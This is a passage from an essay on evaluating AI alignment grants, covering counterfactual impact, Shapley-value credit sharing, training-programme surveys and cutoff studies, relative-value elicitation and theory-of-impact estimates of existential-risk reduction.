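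Some results were hard to judge even when the facts were clear. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, apparently as a distraction, and the rival unexpectedly won. Alexander asked whether that counted as a success but didn't answer. He didn't sort the projects into categories, so his updates don't give a success rate to compare with Sempere's.

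Alexander's doubts about his science grants also apply to alignment research. Many of the scientists reported success and could point to published papers, but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed. Lobbying groups impressed him most, though he suspected they might just be better than scientists at making their work sound successful. A difference like that is a serious problem when all the evidence comes from the grantees, and it would also affect a comparison between alignment theorists and people who make videos.

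He concluded that in almost every case where he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubt had proved correct. That would be useful for a grantmaker to know, but he didn't list any doubts he had recorded at the time, so nobody else can check it.

To check whether the whole programme had been worthwhile, Alexander estimated that companies it had helped start were worth about $50 million, of which an early investor might own 5%, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to such companies. He supposed that the other four-fifths, which were charitable, might have done equally well, making them "worth" $10 million. He treated this only as a sanity check. A retrospective would need to test the assumption that the charities did as well as the companies, and one company accounted for much of the $50 million.

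### The LTFF's own evaluations

The LTFF was in a better position than Sempere to review its grants, since it had the applications and received progress reports from grantees every six months. In the 2024 discussion about the video game, its chair agreed that the fund should publish more retrospectives. He said it had commissioned some evaluations but had been unhappy with the results, and that he was looking for a better approach. He didn't say what was wrong with the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators did poor work, lacked information or ran into the same difficulties as Sempere. This also makes it harder for other funders to avoid the same problem.

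He wanted future reviews to cover technical AI safety, broken down by research area or by views about AI, and to treat governance, communication and training separately. This would help with a weakness of Sempere's table, which mixes research with videos and a community centre. But it would also leave fewer grants in each group. If a fund divided 23 grants among six areas, each would have about four, and a single missing result could change an area's success rate by 25 percentage points.

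Bergal's 2023 post, written as she stepped down as chair, contains the closest thing to a verdict from inside the fund. She named seven grantees who stood out among those she thought had been "great", including Miles, Vanessa Kosoy and MATS. She was unusually well placed to judge the fund's work, but these are again selected successes, and she didn't list grants that had disappointed her.

The LTFF appears to have closed without publishing a retrospective. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* doesn't review the results of the fund's grants. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, doesn't seem to have published a retrospective either, but it opened too recently to have much to review. EA Funds has promised that the new fund's quarterly reports will include some assessment of impact and explain representative grants. The first report can cover only grants that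 are a few months old, which is too early to show what most of them achieved. It could still record what the fund expects from each grant, including those it doesn't discuss publicly, so that a reviewer in 2028 will know what the fund expected.

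## Estimating what would have happened without the grant

Sempere's ratings of the LTFF's grants don't show how much would have happened without the fund. For example, if Robert Miles could have paid for the same videos with his other income, his grant changed very little, even though it did better than expected.

To estimate the difference a grant made, a fund has to consider whether another funder would have paid for the work, whether someone would have done it without funding, and how much later it would have happened. Other funders can say whether they were close to making the grant themselves. Grantees have some idea of what they would have done without the grant, and researchers working on the same problem can judge how soon someone else would have done the same work.

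### The detector grant, worked through

Take the invented $150,000 grant to two researchers who want to build a detector of false answers in 2027. Suppose that a working detector at the end of that year is worth 100 points, compared with never having one. The fund makes these guesses:

- There is a 40% chance that a second funder would have paid the full amount at the same time.
- If nobody else had paid, there is a one-in-three chance that another group would have built an equally good detector a year later. That is 20% of all cases.
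- In the remaining 40% of cases, nobody would have built one.

The detector will be useful for about four years before something better replaces it, so a year's delay would reduce its value by a quarter.

If the second funder would have paid for the detector anyway, the grant leaves that funder with an extra $150,000 instead of adding a detector. Suppose the funder spends the money on its next-best project, which is worth 60 points.

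| What would have happened without the grant | Chance | What the grant adds | Points | Chance × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second funder pays | 40% | The second funder's next-best project | 60 | 24 |
| Another group builds the detector a year later | 20% | The detector, a year sooner | 25 | 5 |
| Nobody builds it | 40% | The detector | 100 | 40 |

The expected gain is 69 points. A fund would estimate 100 if it took full credit for the detector, and 45 if it treated its money as wasted whenever someone else would have paid.

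The table leaves out what the two researchers would have done with their year if nobody had paid them. If they would have done other safety work worth 20 points, the expected gain falls by 12 points to 57. This is easy to forget because the fund's records don't include the work they gave up.

The value of the freed money is hard to estimate. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a model in which funders with similar aims act as if they shared one budget, so any money that someone else's grant frees up goes to the most cost-effective opportunity still open. This approximation is reasonable for two funders who would choose much the same projects, but alignment funders sometimes disagree about whether a project helps or harms. If the second funder would spend the money on something the first considers mildly harmful, worth −20 points, the expected gain in the table drops from 69 to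 37.

If an alignment fund's grant attracts money from a second funder, the fund should subtract the value of whatever the second funder would have supported instead from its estimate of the grant's impact. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates this with an imaginary charity that gets a government to spend $5,000 on handing out a magic pill, which saves 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with that money, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750.

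Even in global health, where outcomes are easier to measure, estimates of what would have happened without a grant are rough. GiveWell publishes a 25th to 75th percentile range for how much its grants divert other funders' spending, and says these estimates are very uncertain.

### Dividing credit between funders

Suppose instead that the detector costs $300,000 and two funders each pay half. Half the money would be useless by itself, so if either funder had refused, there would be no detector. Each can therefore truthfully say that its grant made a difference of 100 points, and together they claim 200 points for a detector worth 100.

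Funders can also receive too little credit in total. If either funder would have paid the full $300,000 alone, each can say that the detector would have existed without its grant. Their claimed impacts then add up to zero, ignoring any money freed for other uses, even though they funded the detector.

These claims don't add up because each one removes a single funder and leaves the other in place. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, gives shares that do add up. It imagines the funders joining one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds when it joins. For two funders, A and B:

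Credit for A = ½ × [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

Here v is the value a given set of funders would have produced without the others. In both cases above, each funder gets 50 points.

The shares can also be unequal. Suppose A could have paid for a smaller version of the detector worth 60 points, B could have paid for a rough prototype worth 20, and together they pay for the full version worth 100.

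| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 60 | 40 |
| B joins first | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

If each funder counted everything that would have been lost without its grant, A would claim 80 and B would claim 40, for a total of 120.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argued that the difficulty of the calculation was one of the main obstacles to using the method, and Sempere put a calculator online. For most grants, though, finding the numbers to enter is harder than the arithmetic. To divide the credit for FAR.AI's work among its five principal supporters, someone would have to estimate what FAR.AI would have done with the money from each of the 31 possible combinations of those supporters.

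Sempere also gives an example in which claiming credit the usual way leads donors to a worse choice. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each can claim 15 units, more than the 10 from Q or R. But funding Q and R would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each donor only 7.5 units for P, so by that measure Q and R are the better choice.

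Critics of the Shapley value reply that it gives the wrong answer when the other donor's decision is already fixed. If Bob has irrevocably given his $1,000 to P, Alice can produce 15 units by completing P's funding or 10 by funding Q. If she chose the option with the larger Shapley value, she would fund Q, and the world would be 5 units worse off. She should instead compare what happens if she gives with what happens if she doesn't. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when someone has to divide the credit without counting it twice, as Manifund might when it decides which regrantors deserve bigger budgets.

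### Timaeus

Timaeus, the research group that four Manifund regrantors supported in 2023, is an unusually well-documented example of how a grant can affect when research starts. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that this was the group's first research funding and let them "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, including $500,000 from the SFF, but says this was not guaranteed.

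So the regrantors probably paid for several extra months of Timaeus, plus a somewhat better chance that it would exist at all. If the speed-up was four months, the $143,200 came to about $36,000 a month. This seems easier to defend than Manifund's claim of a 53-fold return, although nobody has estimated what those months were worth.

Hoogland is also "pretty sure" that the grant played a significant role in securing the later funding, because other funders could see who was backing the group and why. If so, the regrantors can claim some credit for what the SFF's $500,000 achieved, minus what the SFF would otherwise have achieved with it.

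MATS also has a claim to some of the credit for Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than most funders could. MATS has quoted Hoogland as saying that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come into existence without MATS, but more than a year later. MATS's account and the regrantors' may both be true. If Hubinger would not have backed a stranger, and Hoogland would have had to wait months for another funder, then MATS and the regrantors sped up the work by some of the same months, and adding their claims together would count those months twice.

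### The MATS alumni surveys

In a MATS survey from about two years ago, 78% of the alumni who responded said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In response to a separate question, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Only 46% of the alumni responded. If every alumnus had a publication to answer about, the true figure could be as low as 36%, if all the nonrespondents would have said their papers would have happened anyway, or as high as 90%, if none would have. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who feel MATS helped them a lot are probably more willing to fill in its survey. The 78% also combines two quite different answers. One is "possibly", which someone could honestly choose if they thought there was a 20% chance that their paper depended on MATS.

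Participants may find it easier to say what they would have done with the time. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars, who could choose more than one answer, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said they might have done it with one, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. MATS may have added an alignment researcher when a scholar would otherwise have gone to a technology company, while a scholar who would have done alignment research alone gained a mentor and perhaps worked faster.

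30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. An evaluator who later audited the field's training programmes treated this as a warning sign, since people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. That may be true, but the answer only shows that they would have attended unpaid, and they may still have needed the course.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. An unsigned analysis, apparently by MATS, treats the results as an upper limit on the programme's effect because successful alumni were more likely to reply. When respondents said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Unlike better skills, which add something to the field, a stronger résumé may only help one good candidate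 get a job ahead of another.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers work on research projects in small teams. Arb Research, a consultancy the camp hired to assess its impact, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp. Its main result was an estimated cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

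In reply to a question, AI Safety Camp divided the organisers' proposed yearly budget by the number of new researchers. It assumed about 100 participants a year, not counting project leads.

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The headline range pairs the cheap camp with the low success rate and the expensive camp with the high one. Allowing every combination gives a range of $6,000 to $60,000, and the ratio of its top to its bottom is four times as large. In a later funding appeal by AI Safety Camp, participant stipends made up most of the difference between a basic budget and a $300,000 one. The headline range therefore makes most sense if stipends help many more people become researchers. If stipends don't affect the success rate, paying them makes each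 additional researcher cost about five times as much.

The budget also leaves out the time of participants and project leaders. The 5% to 10% figure depends on a judgement about who needed the camp. Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who seem to have made a big step forward there might have done so anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who considered the camp for the LTFF, had a different objection. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps but recommended against funding a later one because he thought its project leaders were markedly worse. If he was right, a success rate based on earlier camps would be too high for those now seeking donations.

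The camp can also point to individual alumni. One guessed that without it he would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later. Another, who gave the camp €5,000, thought there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it. These accounts are strong evidence that the camp changes some careers, but they can't show whether it changes one participant's in ten or one in a hundred.

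### An audit of 17 training programmes

All of these estimates rely on people imagining what would have happened without the programme. A fund can check them against what happened to similar people who didn't take part. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, and found that none had published such a comparison.

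| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| A measure of success fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Cautions about method beside its main figure | 2 |

The auditor counts at least $70 million in funding for such programmes. The audit covers only what the programmes have made public, and Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail but not published the results. ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded by releasing its own assessment. The assessment included a response rate and a cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort.

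The auditor also asked whether each new researcher is a net addition to the field. If a MATS graduate gets a job at a safety organisation that they would not have got without MATS, but the organisation would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the field has gained very little. Whether the organisation would have found someone as good depends on how scarce good junior researchers are, and one estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Comparing participants with rejected applicants can't settle this, since the person who missed out on the job may never have applied to the programme. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

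Even if an employer would have hired a good candidate without a training programme, the programme may reduce the work of finding one. A count of additional researchers would not include that benefit.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

A programme can't fairly compare its participants with everyone it rejected, because it chose the participants for being promising. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* analysed past cohorts and found that, given one participant who later published and one who didn't, information from their applications would identify the one who published roughly 75% of the time. The samples were small and the true figure is probably lower, but even a modest link between applications and later publication means that accepted applicants would probably have done better than rejected ones without any training.

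The auditor's proposal is a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below the cutoff for acceptance. Their applications were almost equally good, so a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. The steps are:

1. Choose the measure of success before looking at any results. The auditor suggests working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
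2. Take the application scores from a past round and list the people close to the cutoff on both sides.
3. Look up what they are doing now from public sources such as LinkedIn, so that the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey. The person doing this should not know who was accepted.
4. Estimate the size of the jump at the cutoff, allowing for the general tendency of people with higher scores to do better.

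The simplest version of the last step fits this equation:

Chance of success = a + b × (score − cutoff) + τ × accepted

Here *accepted* is 1 for people who got in and 0 for the rest, b is how much the outcome changes with each extra point on the application, and τ is the effect of the programme for someone at the cutoff.

Suppose several programmes pool their records and find 100 people who just got in and 100 who just missed. Eighteen months later, 50% of the first group and 35% of the second work in the field, a difference of 15 percentage points. The uncertainty comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

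Standard error = √(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.069

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.5 to 28.5 points, so the programme probably helps, but the effect could be small or large. An AI Safety Camp organiser guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per person. At that price, 100 places cost $5 million, and each additional person in the field could have cost anywhere from $175,000 to more than $3 million.

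Part of the 15-point gap may also come from differences between the groups that existed before the programme. If the accepted group's average score was two points higher, and each extra point raises the chance of success by three percentage points, the programme is responsible for only nine of the 15. Rejected applicants who get in next time, or join a similar programme, make the effect look smaller than it is. If 30 of the 100 did so and benefited just as much, a true effect of about 21 percentage points would show up as 15.

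A study of this size would detect a real 15-point effect less than 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 165 people in each group, and more if the analysis properly adjusts for the scores. The auditor listed cohorts of 60 at MATS, 30 at ARENA and 12 to 16 at LASR Labs, and only some of those people were close to the cutoff. Pooling programmes would help but would hide differences between them. Finding no clear effect in a small study would not mean that the training doesn't work.

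MATS has since grown, but its selection process makes the cutoff harder to find. According to an unsigned analysis that appears to be by MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and for the main research track a score decided which 600 or so advanced. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. Comparing people on either side of 600th place would show almost nothing, because mentors hardly ever ranked the weakest of those who advanced. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first on the waiting list, which had about 63 people.

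### The call for a lottery

A lottery would remove most of the remaining doubt about whether the two groups were alike. One commenter on the audit, drawing on practice in global health, suggested that MATS choose one cohort at random from its best applicants and follow both the winners and the losers, for three to five years if it wanted to measure career progress. Another commenter thought a lottery could be fair if MATS explained it beforehand, and suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified.

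A MATS staff member objected that mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers, the best of them want only the strongest applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. He also thought that with perhaps only a few years until AI matches human abilities, a weaker cohort would be harmful, particularly if it wasted the best mentors' time. The results would take six to 18 months to appear.

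These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in. A smaller lottery might also be acceptable. Each mentor could take their favourites as usual and, if they couldn't decide between two people for the last place, let MATS toss a coin.

The same staff member said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, so it shouldn't be judged only by whether they would have entered the field eventually without it. Evaluators could also use a comparison group to measure this speed-up, by recording how long each person took to find a first job in the field. If 50% of participants and 35% of near misses were working in AI safety after 18 months, but 60% of both groups were after four years, the programme would have brought people into the field sooner without increasing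 the number working there after four years. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years could still have got most of what it wanted.

A harder problem is that no rejected applicants are comparable to the best participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for such programmes, including ML4Good's, said that a course for 15 people is mostly for the best three, who may well have more impact than the other 12 combined. A cutoff study, or a lottery for the last places, would measure the effect only on the weakest people accepted.

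The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. It may do more to raise borderline applicants' chances of entering the field, but a small benefit to an exceptional researcher can still be worth more. If one participant would do work worth 50 ordinary careers and the programme makes it 5% better, that adds the equivalent of 2.5 careers. Raising a borderline applicant's chance of an ordinary career by 15 percentage points adds 0.15. A cutoff study can therefore help a programme decide whether to expand from 60 places to 70, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

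### Cutoff studies of science grants

In other sciences, researchers have used funding cutoffs to study research grants as well as training grants. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A likely reason, according to Jacob and Lefgren, was that scientists who were denied NIH grants found other funding.

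Someone who counted only the papers published after the grant would have credited the NIH with about 15 publications when it had added one. NIH grants may also have freed other funders' money for other scientists, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a study of the applicants' own papers.

Narrowly missing a grant can greatly reduce a researcher's later funding. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant for early-career researchers. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000. The study found no sign that this was because the first grant had helped the winners achieve more. Part of the gap arose because the losing applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards. This is a reason for an alignment fund to be careful about treating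 follow-on funding as evidence of good work.

The Alignment Project could try something similar with the 41 shortlisted teams that didn't win one of its 60 grants. In two years, the AI Security Institute could ask each team whether another funder paid, whether they did the work anyway and when they finished. Their answers would provide direct evidence on all three parts of the counterfactual, though the institute would still need to adjust for the panel's scores.

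With so few teams, the estimate would be imprecise. If 70% of the funded teams and 45% of the others had completed their projects, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 44 percentage points. But the institute already has the contact details, and even counting how many of the 41 unfunded teams found money elsewhere would give better evidence than asking the funded teams what they would have done without the grant.

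## Putting a number on the value of a grant or a paper

The detector example used invented values of 100 points for a working detector and 60 for another funder's next-best project. A real fund has to estimate these values. It can ask people how many times more valuable one thing is than another and combine their answers into a scale, or it can estimate the probability of each step in a grant's theory of impact and multiply those probabilities.

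### Combining ratios

Suppose a judge compares three papers: one introduces a detector, one offers a benchmark for testing it, and one surveys earlier work. She says the detector paper is 20 times as valuable as the benchmark, the benchmark 10 times as valuable as the survey, and the detector paper 25 times as valuable as the survey. Her first two answers imply that the detector paper should be 200 times as valuable as the survey.

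Averaging ratios directly gives misleading results. If one judge says A is worth ten times B and another says a tenth, the two should cancel out, but the average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5. Their base-10 logarithms are 1 and −1, which average to 0, and that converts back to a ratio of 1. So the fund takes the logarithm of each answer, averages each paper's row (counting 0 for the comparison with itself), and converts the average back to a ratio.

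| Paper | Against the detector paper | Against the benchmark | Against the survey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector paper | 0 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark | −1.30 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Survey | −1.40 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.80 |

The detector paper is 1.0 above the benchmark, which means it is worth 10 times as much. The benchmark is 0.7 above the survey, so it is worth 5 times as much, and the detector paper is 1.7 above the survey, so it is worth 50 times as much. These ratios are consistent, since 10 × 5 = 50, and each differs from the judge's own answer by a factor of two.

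Jonas Moss wrote a post in 2022 on the statistics behind this. A commenter who appears to be Moss restated the model under *Relative value functions*, a post from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute:

log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(true ratio of A to B) + error

The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. Linear regression then finds the values that minimize the total of the squared errors, which the commenter called essentially a solved problem since 1952. When a judge has compared every pair once, regression gives the same result as averaging the rows. It also works with fewer comparisons, as long as they connect all the items, so a judge with 15 items doesn't have to compare all 105 pairs.

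The model can't correct an error that every judge shares. If all the judges overrate papers from famous laboratories, their errors aren't centred on zero, and adding more judges only makes the fund more confident in a wrong answer.

### Fifteen research documents

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and many had nothing to do with alignment. An app showed each researcher two documents at a time, and the researcher estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

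To combine the answers, Sempere picked a reference document and averaged the logarithms over every route to it, whether direct or through other documents. In the three-paper example, this would give equal weight to the direct answer of 25 and the indirect answer of 200, putting the detector paper at about 71 times the survey. Regression gives the indirect answer less weight because it contains two errors, and the result is 50.

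The six researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders, but their ratios were much less consistent. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency, but one of his ratios was still 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

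The six people also used very different scales. Fin Moorhouse valued his top document about 126,000 times as highly as his bottom one, a spread of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Leech's spread was 12.6 orders of magnitude, and the average was 7.6, a ratio of about 40 million. This average measures the range of each person's ratings, so it could be just as large if all six had agreed perfectly.

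Leech defended the width of his spread by comparing a stub of a wiki page with the book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue over 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new ideas, which together give 11 orders of magnitude. Because multiplying a few rough guesses can produce an enormous ratio, it is important to check whether the guesses overlap. For instance, a book may have more readers partly because it contains more new ideas, in which case the calculation counts some of the same advantage twice.

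Linchuan Zhang, another of the six, doubted that he had useful intuitions. He thought most of the impact of research depended on whether very specific events had happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report, and that he would have to think deeply about each case to know whether they had. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant. Sempere had hoped to build a shared unit of research value from the results, but decided that the method needed improving first.

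### Nine AI safety grants

Later that year, Sempere tried again with grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* asked six researchers to value the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. The grants included $1,145,000 for research at Berkeley, $429,770 for work at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts. This time he defined value more carefully, as the difference each grant had made, judged with hindsight. Participants gave ranges instead of single numbers.

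The experiment had four stages:

1. Participants compared pairs of grants in the app.
2. Most of them also filled in a tree. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the types with one year of Paul Christiano's work.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, dividing roughly 100 points among the nine.

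In many cases, the range a participant gave for a grant in the app didn't overlap with the one they gave in the tree. The grant hadn't changed, so at least one of the ranges must have been far too narrow. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, with many covering only a factor of ten.

After the discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but overlap is a lenient test of agreement because a very wide range overlaps with almost anything. For the Oxford grant, the narrowest of the six final ranges was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and all six included the numbers from 48 to 54. One participant, whose range was −16 to 54, thought the grant might have done harm, while another was confident that it accounted for at least about half the value of all nine grants.

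This agreement could mean that the estimates became more accurate, if participants learned facts from one another, such as what had become of a project. They may also have deferred to whoever seemed to know most about each grant, which would help if they chose the right person, or they may have wanted to avoid looking foolish. Sempere considered the agreement weak evidence of accuracy. It may be weaker still, because he had given everyone the same briefing, and some participants complained that it contained his opinions. In the study of NIH panels, discussion led members of the same panel to agree more, but different panels still disagreed as much as before.

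Sempere suggested having a separate group make its own estimates. A fund with enough willing judges could split them in two and have each half discuss the grants separately. If both halves moved towards the same answer, they were probably responding to facts about the grants, although judges from the same small field could still share a mistake. If the halves settled on different answers, conformity would more likely explain the agreement within each half.

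None of these figures takes cost into account. The Berkeley grant cost more than 11 times as much as the one to AI Impacts, so if it was worth twice as much, the AI Impacts grant still produced nearly six times as much value per dollar.

### A larger test, on software

Most of the recent evidence on this kind of judgement comes from Deep Funding, which divides money among the software projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. *Deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair of projects, they agreed on which mattered more 89% of the time for a mixed collection of minor projects, but only 63% of the time for major projects of similar quality.

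Agreement by chance would be 50%. The 63% comes from only 60 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 75%. The hard decisions at an alignment fund are also between similar proposals, those just above and just below the funding bar. Jurors who thought for longer didn't seem to make better decisions, but nobody knew the right answers, so the analysis could only compare jurors with one another.

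The ratios were noisier still. One entrant in a related contest, described in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, used least squares to fit scores for 45 projects to 374 of the jurors' comparisons, with an average squared error of 4.2. If the entrant used natural logarithms, a juror's ratio typically differed from the ratio implied by the fitted scores by a factor of about eight.

Deep Funding's organisers have debated dropping the ratios and asking only which project is better. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, which describes how they are allocating $350,000, they kept the ratios so that the money wouldn't be spread too evenly and projects couldn't gain by splitting themselves up. An alignment fund would have the same problem if it knew only which of two grants was better, because it couldn't tell whether to give the better one twice as much or 50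 times as much.

Language models can also make these comparisons. Another entrant in the contest had nine models, including GPT-5, compare the projects 612 times after searching online, and reported that their answers predicted the jurors' answers quite well. Using models could make such comparisons much cheaper, but a model that imitates a panel perfectly will also repeat its mistakes.

### Vague items and negative values

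*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 50 usable answers from blog readers with experience in AI alignment. They compared the value of various goods with that of one extra technical alignment researcher trained by a programme like MATS. Their answers for one of these goods, $1 million for a capable grantmaker, implied a median value of $125,000 per researcher.

By the same medians, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million, the same as 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 people who make good explanatory videos. One commenter found this far too low for a government that can regulate every leading US laboratory. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that almost any clarification would drastically change their answer. A third said that even "an exceptional technical researcher" could describe people whose impact differed by a factor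 of 10,000. When the items are this vague, two people can give the same ratio but mean different things.

Negative values cause a more basic problem, because a negative number has no ordinary logarithm. In his first experiment on grants, Sempere averaged the logarithms of estimates without considering that some estimates might be negative, which he said "wrought havoc" with the results. A value near zero is almost as bad, because if the benchmark might be worth anything from −1 to 1, there is no useful way to say how many times more valuable the detector paper is.

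A ratio can also hide whether a grant helps or harms. *Relative value functions* gives an example in which two people agree on the ratio between two lab-grown meat projects, although one thinks both do good and the other thinks both do harm. In alignment, two reviewers could agree that one test for deception matters three times as much as another but disagree about whether such tests help or harm. The reviewer who thinks they help would fund the more important test, while the other would most want to avoid funding it.

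A fund can avoid these problems by asking judges to divide points between two items, allowing negative scores, and taking ordinary averages. The post proposes storing both items' values together instead of only their ratio. Ratios are still useful, according to the post, because a judge may have no idea whether an interpretability paper is worth one unit or 1,000, yet be confident that a second paper on the same subject is worth about twice as much. If the fund records only a wide range for each paper, it loses that comparison, which is the most useful thing the judge knew.

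### Multiplying along a theory of impact

A fund can use a scale of ratios to compare grants, but to judge whether any of them is worth making, it needs to connect the scale to its final goal. One participant in Sempere's second experiment did this by estimating that a year of Christiano's work lowered *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, by 0.03%. That estimate converts every value in the tree into an amount of risk, so if it is ten times too high, all of those amounts are too.

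The second method estimates the amount of risk directly. Sempere illustrated it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, which had received the $429,770 grant. He broke its possible impact into steps:

- There is a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most things people can, before 2030.
- If so, there is a 30% chance that it happens in Britain.
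- If so, there is a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it.
- If so, GovAI's work raises the chance that it goes well from 50% to 55%.

The calculation is:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

This is a reduction in existential risk of 0.162 percentage points, or 16.2 *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). Sempere gives half that, 8.1 basis points, probably because he also multiplied by the initial 50% chance of success, which the five-point improvement already accounts for.

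The last step matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Sempere chose the five points mostly because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now ran long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this method very crude and said a better estimate could be below 0.5 points or above 5.

The calculation also covers only one route to impact. It would leave out any benefit from GovAI influencing an American company or training someone who later improved a law, so the estimate could be too low. Optimism at each step could also make it too high. If all four numbers were 1.5 times too large, the result would be about five times too large.

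### Ranges in place of single numbers

Sempere then replaced each number with a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the right value. He used a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. The last column below shows how the result changes when one input moves from the bottom of its range to the top while the others stay at their original values.

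| Input | Single number | Range | Average over the range | Result in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9% | 1.4 to 40.5 |
| In Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% | 5.4 to 27 |
| By DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% | 14.4 to 18 |
| Improvement due to GovAI | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points | 0.3 to 32.4 |

Multiplying the four averages gives about 5.2 basis points. Sempere reports 52, ten times as much, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. The median is only about 1.1 basis points, and the 90% range runs from about 0.06 to 20. Most of the expected value therefore comes from a small chance that GovAI matters a great deal.

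The average fell from 16.2 to 5.2 because Sempere's ranges had lower averages than his single numbers, especially for GovAI's own effect, about which he said he had changed his mind. Writing a range made him ask how low the number could plausibly be. Switching to ranges doesn't lower the result by itself if the inputs are independent, because the average of the product is then the product of the averages, however wide the ranges are.

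If the inputs are correlated, the average changes too. For example, if AGI arrives early, GovAI will have had less time to influence how DeepMind handles it. High values of the first input would then tend to go with low values of the last, and the true average would be below 5.2.

This calculation also assumes that GovAI did no harm, because a lognormal range can't include negative numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its work improves the odds by five points and a 40% chance that it worsens them by three, perhaps by making a company overconfident. The average improvement is then 1.8 points, and the single-number estimate falls from 16.2 basis points to 5.8. Unlike averaging logarithms, this method handles negative values easily, but evaluators have to remember to include them.

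### Dollars per basis point

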